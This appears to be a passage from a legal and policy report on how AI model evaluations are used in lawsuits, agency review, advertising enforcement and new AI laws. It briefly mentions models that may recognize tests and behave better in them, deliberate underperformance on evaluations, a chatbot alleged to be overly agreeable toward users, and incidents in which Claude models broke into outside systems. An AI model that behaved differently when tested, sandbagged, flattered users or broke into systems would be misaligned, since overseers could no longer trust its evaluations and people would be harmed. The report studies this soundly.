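As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on the reliability of a model evaluation in the suits against AI developers. The claims still show how the parties might use an evaluation.

Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, each in its own courts, so state rather than federal evidence rules will apply. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, that the chatbot can reinforce delusions and encourage self-harm, and that the company misled consumers about its safety. Florida had sued in June. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that British Columbia sued in September and that OpenAI faces dozens of private suits. OpenAI says that a court has coordinated several mental health cases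 into one proceeding in California.

Because the states allege deception, they would benefit most from internal test results that contradicted OpenAI's public statements at the time. In its defense, OpenAI says that its protections for young users are ones "many other AI products lack". Tests of rival chatbots could support or undermine this claim, and would raise the same questions about matching conditions as Harrington's crash tests.

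Some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated. If a judge granted this, the developer would have to prove that its model behaves well, rather than the plaintiff having to prove harm. The developer would then have to explain why a model that may recognize a test would behave the same way outside it.

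In November 2026 nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five companies in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced AI models. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. The plaintiffs could probably offer each leader's warnings against that leader's company as party statements. The warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of a possible danger, but much weaker evidence of how likely the danger is, because they are forecasts rather than measurements.

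### One evaluation under Rule 702

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published test results for an update to ChatGPT's default model that it had released on October 3. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an automated evaluation rated the new version 91 percent compliant with the company's desired behavior on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77 percent for the August 15 version.

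Suppose a man used the August version in September 2025 and then harmed himself. His family sues in federal court, and their expert wants to testify that this version answered unsafely in nearly a quarter of conversations about suicide and that a safer design was possible.

Rule 702(a) requires that expert testimony help the jury decide a disputed fact. Both statements could help because they concern whether the design was defective. But the score measures compliance with OpenAI's written guides to good and bad answers, which the company also used to train the model. An answer could depart from the guides without endangering anyone, or follow them and still be wrong for this man. The expert would need a clinician to explain how compliance relates to safety.

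Rule 702(b) requires sufficient facts or data, and the number of conversations is sufficient. If the results are independent, the 14-point gap between the versions has a margin of error of about 3 points. Even a margin twice that size would be too small to explain the gap.

A more serious weakness is that OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to draw bad answers, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The expert can therefore say that the August version failed in nearly a quarter of the selected conversations about suicide, but cannot apply that rate to conversations about suicide in general.

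The selection may also exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes similar tests as built around cases where the company's existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. Two versions of a model could each fail on 10 percent of all conversations but have unrelated weak spots. If half of a test consists of conversations that the old version fails and the other half is a random sample, the old version will score 45 percent and the new one 90 percent, although neither is safer overall.

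OpenAI's estimate from conversations with real users partly addresses this concern, because nobody selected those conversations for difficulty. The company estimated that noncompliant answers about self-harm in them fell by 65 percent. But that estimate reflects other new safeguards as well as the updated model, and it depends on a detection system that OpenAI says produces false alarms.

Rule 702(c) requires reliable methods, so the expert would have to show that the grader that produced the 91 and 77 percent scores is reliable. Clinicians did not produce those scores. In a separate exercise, psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 answers on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, and agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time.

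How good 74 percent agreement is depends on how often the clinicians objected to an answer. If each clinician called half of the answers undesirable, two of them would agree 50 percent of the time by chance. If each objected to only one in five, they would agree 68 percent of the time by chance, and 74 percent would be only slightly better. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, 74 percent is 0.48 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. The expert would need to know which case is closer to the truth and how often the automated grader agreed with the clinicians.

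The clinicians' results cannot confirm the improvement from August to October either, because the clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o, an older model. They found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers about self-harm. *ChatGPT*, a report by the German technology site heise, noted the change of comparison and called the reason unclear.

A careful opponent would also notice that OpenAI's two documents give different self-harm scores. The addendum lists two self-harm tests, on which the August version scored 87.4 and 80.5 percent and the October version scored 93.3 and 89.0 percent. The other document's figure of 77 percent for the August version is lower than both of its scores in the addendum, so it cannot be their average. The addendum counts answers without disallowed content, and the 77 percent figure may come from a stricter standard or a different set of conversations. But the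 two documents' figures for delusions and emotional reliance are nearly identical. The family's lawyers should get an explanation for the difference during discovery, before their expert is asked about it at trial.

Rule 702(d) requires the expert to have applied the method reliably to this case, which depends first on whether the evaluation tested the version the man used. The 77 percent score is for the right version if he used the default model. If he chose another model, or if OpenAI routed his messages to one, as it did with some sensitive conversations, the score might be for a model that never answered him. A person harmed in the spring of 2025 could not have used either tested version.

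The length of his conversations also matters. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were 95 percent reliable in long conversations, but this figure can't be compared with the 91 percent because it comes from a different set of conversations. In a later post, OpenAI wrote that signs of risk can be "spread across messages". If OpenAI relied on tests of short exchanges, the family could quote that as the company's own statement.

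An opinion would have a fair chance of admission if it stated only what the evaluation measured, which is that noncompliant answers on a set of hard conversations fell from 23 percent to 9 percent after an update. But Rule 407 would probably keep out the October figure of 9 percent as proof of a defect, because OpenAI released the update after the man was hurt. The family could use that figure if OpenAI claimed that a safer version had not been feasible. The August figure of 23 percent would not raise the same problem, although OpenAI published it later. OpenAI could not use the updated version's 91 percent compliance rate to show that the man had received a safe product, because he never used that version.

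### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will soon give European claimants a different way to get and use test results. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026 (a May 2026 correction changed the date from December 9). It treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. People can claim for death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. Each member state has to put the directive into its own law.

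A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, but only what is necessary and proportionate. Judges must consider trade secrets and can order measures to protect them. Judges can also require a party to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. For an AI evaluation, that might mean presenting the raw transcripts with an explanation of the grader and the scores.

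The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, the court must presume that the product was defective. An American judge can impose a similar penalty on a party that disobeys a discovery order, but does not have to. The law firm CMS calls the European presumption a departure from current law and expects that it may tempt manufacturers to disclose enormous amounts of material. That could leave a claimant with millions of transcripts and no practical way to find the important ones. The power to demand an understandable presentation would help with this problem.

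A second presumption applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult, even after disclosure, for a claimant to prove a defect or its connection to the harm. The court must then presume what the claimant cannot prove, if the claimant shows that it is likely. A family that could not explain why a model had encouraged their son might still succeed with transcripts and an evaluation showing similar failures. The defendant can rebut either presumption, and a well-designed evaluation of the same version of the model would be an obvious way to try.

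The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a developer that never tested for a danger has no results to disclose. Developers could therefore benefit from not testing, but the directive limits that benefit. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. This standard is objective, so a developer could not rely on its own failure to run a test that others knew how to run. If a developer argued that its model hid the defect by behaving better in tests, the claimant could reply that researchers had already published ways to detect such behavior.

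The directive also treats later fixes differently from Rule 407. A product is not defective merely because the company later released a better version or an update. But courts must take recalls and other safety interventions into account, including the manufacturer's own. A European court could therefore consider the improvement in a case like the one over the October 2025 update, but it could not find the August version defective for that reason alone.

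## AI evaluations before regulators and in challenges to government decisions

U.S. federal agencies can rely on evidence that a judge might exclude from a jury trial. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs most of them, lets an agency receive any relevant evidence at a hearing, and Rule 702 and *Daubert* generally do not bind it. If someone challenges the agency's decision in court, the judge considers whether the record the agency compiled supports the decision, not whether each study was admissible.

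An agency's decision after a formal hearing needs "substantial evidence", which means enough that a reasonable person could accept it as adequate. For regulations and most other decisions, courts ask whether the agency acted arbitrarily or capriciously. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to regulations, held in 1984 that the two tests require about the same factual support.

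That support can be modest. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a vocational expert testified about how many jobs a former carpenter seeking disability benefits could still do. She relied partly on her own private surveys, which she declined to produce because they contained confidential client information. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that her refusal did not automatically disqualify her testimony as substantial evidence. By inference, an agency could rely on an evaluator's score for an AI model even if the evaluator kept the tasks secret, provided the rest of the record made the score believable. Some judges want more. The Seventh Circuit wrote in a 2004 asylum case that the spirit of *Daubert* applies to agencies even though the rule itself does not.

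### How courts review an agency's computer model

*Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), decided by the D.C. Circuit, also concerned ethylene oxide, the gas in *Sommerville*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had tightened emission limits after concluding that people living near certain chemical plants faced four times the cancer risk it normally accepts. That conclusion relied on a statistical model of how cancer risk rises with exposure. EPA took data on workers who had sterilized equipment with the gas, fitted several curves to about 17,000 data points, and picked the one that fitted best overall and also looked right at low doses. Texas's environmental agency used a rival model and estimated a risk about 3,000 times lower.

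The manufacturers objected that the worker study had few direct measurements of exposure before 1978, and that EPA had chosen its curve by "simply eyeballing" the data. In a trial, a judge would have to consider both objections under Rule 702 before letting an expert present the figure. The D.C. Circuit instead gave EPA an "extreme degree of deference", which it said applies especially to statistics. The court checked whether EPA had explained each step and answered the objections, and found that it had. The court also accepted EPA's refusal to rely on a 2019 study that the manufacturers favored, which EPA had rejected because the study did not document its method well enough for anyone to see how it reached its results.

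*Huntsman* came six weeks after the Supreme Court told judges, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, to stop deferring to agencies about what statutes mean. That ruling left in place deference to agencies on facts and scientific judgments.

The same court did reject a model in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994). EPA had to decide which of 189 air pollutants were dangerous in small quantities. It calculated the concentration that a typical factory would produce by emitting ten tons a year, and used that figure for every pollutant. EPA listed a chemical if the figure was at least ten times the exposure it thought a person could tolerate for a lifetime. For MDI, which manufacturers use to make polyurethane foam, the figure was about 100 times that exposure.

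The calculation treated the pollutant, MDI, as a gas at 20°C, but MDI is a solid at that temperature. EPA answered that factories probably emitted it at higher temperatures, although the record showed that it is still solid at 37°C. The court found "no rational relationship" between the model and the chemical.

The court did not object to simplification, and wrote that "a model is meant to simplify reality in order to make it tractable." It accepted another doubtful assumption, that MDI leaves a factory through one chimney instead of leaking out in many places, because the industry had given no specific evidence that MDI was unusual in this respect. EPA lost on the first assumption because the evidence against it was specific and uncontested, and because EPA's reply was little more than a guess. EPA had also dropped a planned check against factories' actual emissions, and the court said it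 would look harder at a model that an agency applies inflexibly.

A model can also fail because its predictions do not match what happened. To set limits on nitrogen oxides, EPA took power plants' fuel use in 1995 or 1996 and multiplied it by growth rates from what the D.C. Circuit (2001) called a widely used planning model. But the rates were for 2001 to 2010, and EPA applied them to 1996 to 2007. According to the summary in ELR's *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2001), the projections fell well short of actual growth in some states, and the court sent the rule back to EPA. EPA then explained the same growth rates more fully, and the court upheld them in 2004, so a challenger who wins this kind of case may get only the same decision with a better argument behind it.

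No court appears to have reviewed an agency decision that relied on an AI evaluation, so what follows is an inference from these cases. Suppose an agency restricts every AI model that scores above a fixed level on a chemistry benchmark. A developer would probably lose if it argued only that the benchmark was crude, or offered only its own, more reassuring test. Transcripts showing that its model had memorized leaked answers would be similar to the evidence that MDI is a solid, and the objection would be stronger if the agency applied the cutoff automatically. The developer would have to submit the transcripts before the agency decided, because courts usually consider only the record the agency had.

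Judicial deference applies whichever side the agency takes. A safety group that sued an agency for clearing a dangerous model would have just as much trouble persuading a judge to prefer the group's evaluation.

### Advertised accuracy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive advertising, compares a company's test with the claim the company based on it. A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC can therefore win a case by showing that the company lacked adequate support for a score when it advertised the score, without proving that the score is false.

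Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that it said could tell "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or an AI model had written a text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, and Workado had not tested it. The students trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3 percent came from their test on academic writing. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other ordinary prose. Its advertisements promised to detect text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, but the students had not used text from any of these in training.

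This was the problem in *Ortiz*, where prosecutors used a program beyond the range of its tests. Workado's position was worse because the students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published the disappointing results.

The FTC publicized one of those results, that the model caught only 53.2 percent of AI-written non-academic text, and the director of its consumer protection bureau said the product "did no better than a coin toss" (FTC, April 2025). That comparison is fair if a marketer wants to know whether AI-written copy will be detected, but it is wrong as a description of the tool's overall accuracy. The FTC also reported that the model's best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI non-academic text was 74.5 percent. If both figures come from the same test, and half the texts were human, the model was right about roughly 96 percent of the human texts, compared with 50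 percent for a coin. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of about 13, meaning that the tool would flag an AI text about 13 times as often as a human one, while a coin's ratio would be 1. Workado's claim was still unsupported, but a student accused of cheating would care much more about the 4 percent of human texts that the tool flagged than about the AI texts it missed.

The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), so no judge decided how much evidence it needed. It may now make claims about its detectors only if it has evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness", in the words of the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), and it must keep that evidence. The version of the order that the FTC released for public comment required the company to post a description of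 the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

These words do not specify how many questions a test needs or who should grade the answers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standard is still developing but will probably require information about how a model was trained and tested. The order binds only Workado, but other companies can learn from it that relying on someone else's score is risky if they do not know which samples produced it.

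Texas reached a similar settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI system summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning that its summaries almost never contained a serious invented statement. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals, at least four of which were using the product. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, the company must explain what any such figure means and how it calculated the figure, unless an independent auditor has substantiated the claim.

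By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations to support its figure at 95 percent confidence, and a reviewer able to recognize one would have had to check every summary against the patient's record. The figure also depends on the definition of "severe hallucination". A summary that leaves out an allergy could kill a patient but might not count as a hallucination, because the system invented nothing. Disclosing the definition lets a hospital see whether the figure covers such omissions, which is probably more useful to it than a more precise figure.

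### People scored by a program

Someone who loses a job or a benefit because of a computer program's output may have a constitutional claim, whether or not the evidence rules apply. The Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause requires a state to use fair procedures before it takes away a person's liberty or property, and property can include a public employee's contract.

Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a score that a private company, SAS, calculated by comparing their students' test results with its software's predictions. Teachers could lose their jobs over a low score. SAS treated the calculation as a trade secret, and the teachers' expert, who had limited access to it, could not reproduce the scores. The district did not check the scores itself. It also did not promptly correct errors it found, because correcting one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores.

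In May 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith held that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. But he rejected their claim that the method was too inaccurate for the district to use, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods. The district settled later that year and agreed not to fire teachers over scores they could not verify.

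Smith therefore gave the teachers a right to check their scores but no right to a good test, whereas a court hearing expert evidence would first ask whether the test was good.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) had the opposite outcome. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, and the judge who sentenced him to prison mentioned his score on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Evidence rules like *Daubert* generally do not apply at sentencing, so Loomis also had to rely on due process. He argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its calculation secret.

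Wisconsin's supreme court upheld Loomis's sentence on three grounds, which Afroze summarizes and criticizes in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*. First, the court said the score had not determined the sentence. Afroze answers that a number can pull a judge's decision toward it even when the judge has other reasons. Second, the court said Loomis had received the score and a general description of the program, but he could not use these to test whether the score was right. Third, the court said he could have challenged the score through an expert, which most defendants cannot afford.

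The court did require any report that gives a judge a COMPAS score to warn that the company keeps its method secret, that the score describes groups of offenders and not the individual, that some studies have raised the question of whether it rates minority offenders as riskier than they are, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. A similar lack of local validation kept the STRmix result out of the *Hillary* trial, but the Wisconsin court let judges use the score with a warning. Because the warnings include no numbers, a judge has to guess how much to discount the score.

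The two cases are easier to reconcile by how the score was used than by how much was secret. Much of the information behind Loomis's score came from his own answers and public records, so he could check it. The judge also had other grounds for the sentence. In Houston, the score could be most of the case against a teacher.

An agency that used an AI model to decide who gets disability benefits would face the Houston problem even if the model had an excellent benchmark score. An applicant would need to know what information the model received, which version decided the case, and whether the same file gets the same answer twice. If the agency had not saved the necessary records, or the developer had retired the model, nobody could check the decision. The EU's AI Act would deal with part of this in advance. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, as Afroze describes them, include technical documentation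 and automatic logs, though in May 2026 negotiators were still discussing whether to delay some of the duties.

### What current rules require of AI developers

Most rules for developers of the largest AI models require them to publish their safety practices. Of the rules in this table, only the European code sets a detailed standard for how well developers must carry out an evaluation.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Standard for the evaluation itself |
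|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with binding law | Rigorous evaluations, usually with outside evaluators as well | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | No, mainly disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | No, mainly disclosure |
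| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Adds an outside check |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Minimum standards for internal controls still to come |

The safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers models powerful enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The act requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. A developer can show that it has done so by following the code, or it can persuade regulators that it has met the requirement some other way.

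Under the code, an evaluation must be internally valid, so that its result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test, and externally valid, so that the result is evidence of how the model behaves outside the test. Others must also be able to reproduce it. Elicitation has to match what a realistic attacker could do, and testers must reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. The code suggests giving a team at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so the two weeks that the developer gave its evaluator in an earlier example would usually be too short.

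The code also requires developers to use qualified outside evaluators in addition to their own. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and publicly and found no suitable evaluators. The second exemption is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer could exploit it by offering terms that good evaluators would refuse.

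If a party offered an AI evaluation in an American court, the opponent could cite the code as one of the "controlling standards" that *Daubert* mentions. NIST's voluntary draft guidance would be less useful, because the code is connected to a legal duty and many leading developers have signed it.

California's law leaves the choice of tests to the developer. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by accurately reporting a poor test. But the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer used a narrow test to support a broad assurance, the state could make an argument like the FTC's in *Workado*.

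New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits. Its law is the first state statute to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A company with an undemanding framework can pass every year if auditors check only whether it followed that framework.

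Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in the White House accord to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before those standards are final. Even the final standards might require a company to have a procedure for approving evaluations without defining what a good evaluation is.

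### What the government would have to prove to block a model

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic has said it will rewrite part of the bill. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the Commerce Department block a model only by petitioning a federal court and showing a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve either the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.

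*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to outside evaluators. Commerce would therefore not get the deference EPA received in *Huntsman*. If Commerce's evaluation and the developer's disagreed as widely as the two models of ethylene oxide did, the judge would have to decide which was right, and could not uphold Commerce's just because Commerce had explained it well.

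The government has already restricted models with much less scrutiny. In June 2026, Commerce ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export-control law unprecedented. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, published a commentary criticizing the administration for giving no public explanation. The main export-control statute exempts decisions under it from ordinary review for arbitrariness. A developer could still bring a constitutional claim, as a Chinese-owned company did after President Obama ordered it to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond.

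To see what the draft bill would demand of an evaluation, suppose Commerce wants to block a model because it could help someone make a bioweapon. Testers ask 200 people with no biology training to try a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in the process. Half of them can use the model and half can only search the internet. Thirty people succeed with the model and ten without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11, which is good evidence that the model helps with this task.

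Commerce would then need a biologist to explain how closely the task resembles making a weapon and what someone who completed it would still have to do. It would also have to show that the model's safeguards would not stop that person. If the testers had used a copy with the safeguards turned off, this would take a second study, in which skilled testers tried to get past the safeguards on the public version. Finally, Commerce would need evidence that the weapon could injure more than 50 people, which no test of an AI model can provide.

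The hardest part would be proving that the risk is imminent. An evaluation measures what a model can do, not whether someone is about to use it to cause harm. Intelligence about a group that was trying to make a weapon might prove imminence, but by then it could be too late to block the model's release. A judge could read "imminent" more broadly, so that a dangerous model's release in the following week would be enough. The draft's supporters would do better to write that meaning into the text than to leave it to a judge.

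Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described a more modest aim. He wrote that Commerce should be able to ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). A good evaluation can prove both. Cimino added that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the standard cannot be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, replied that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court afterward. The June order shows why a developer would want a judge involved early. But under the draft, the public would bear almost all the risk of scientific uncertainty, because a model would stay on the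 market if nobody could prove much about it.

A short emergency order may be part of the answer. Judges can consider evidence that would be inadmissible at trial when deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction, so Commerce might win a brief halt with a preliminary evaluation and use the time to run a better one. The draft would also make the judge consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. The judge would already have considered that harm, but only to decide whether the risk was serious enough to pass the threshold. Under the draft's wording, a risk to 60 people and a risk to a million might count the same when the judge considered the developer's losses.

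If a model might escape its developer's control, a past incident would be better evidence of that risk than most evaluations. The four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems show that such behavior is possible outside a simulation. However, fifteen systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package, which is very far from $1 billion in damage. Commerce would need an expert to explain how a similar incident could cause that much damage, and a judge following *Joiner* would look closely at the expert's reasoning.

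Much of the evidence would come from evaluators that developers pay. The draft forbids payment that depends on the result, and requires evaluators to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. But it would let evaluators certify themselves. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would instead set standards for evaluators and license them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. An evaluator that ran only a few easy tests would probably find nothing to report, and Commerce might never learn that it had a case to bring. If a careless evaluator did find a danger, the developer's lawyers could attack its methods, even though the developer had chosen that evaluator.
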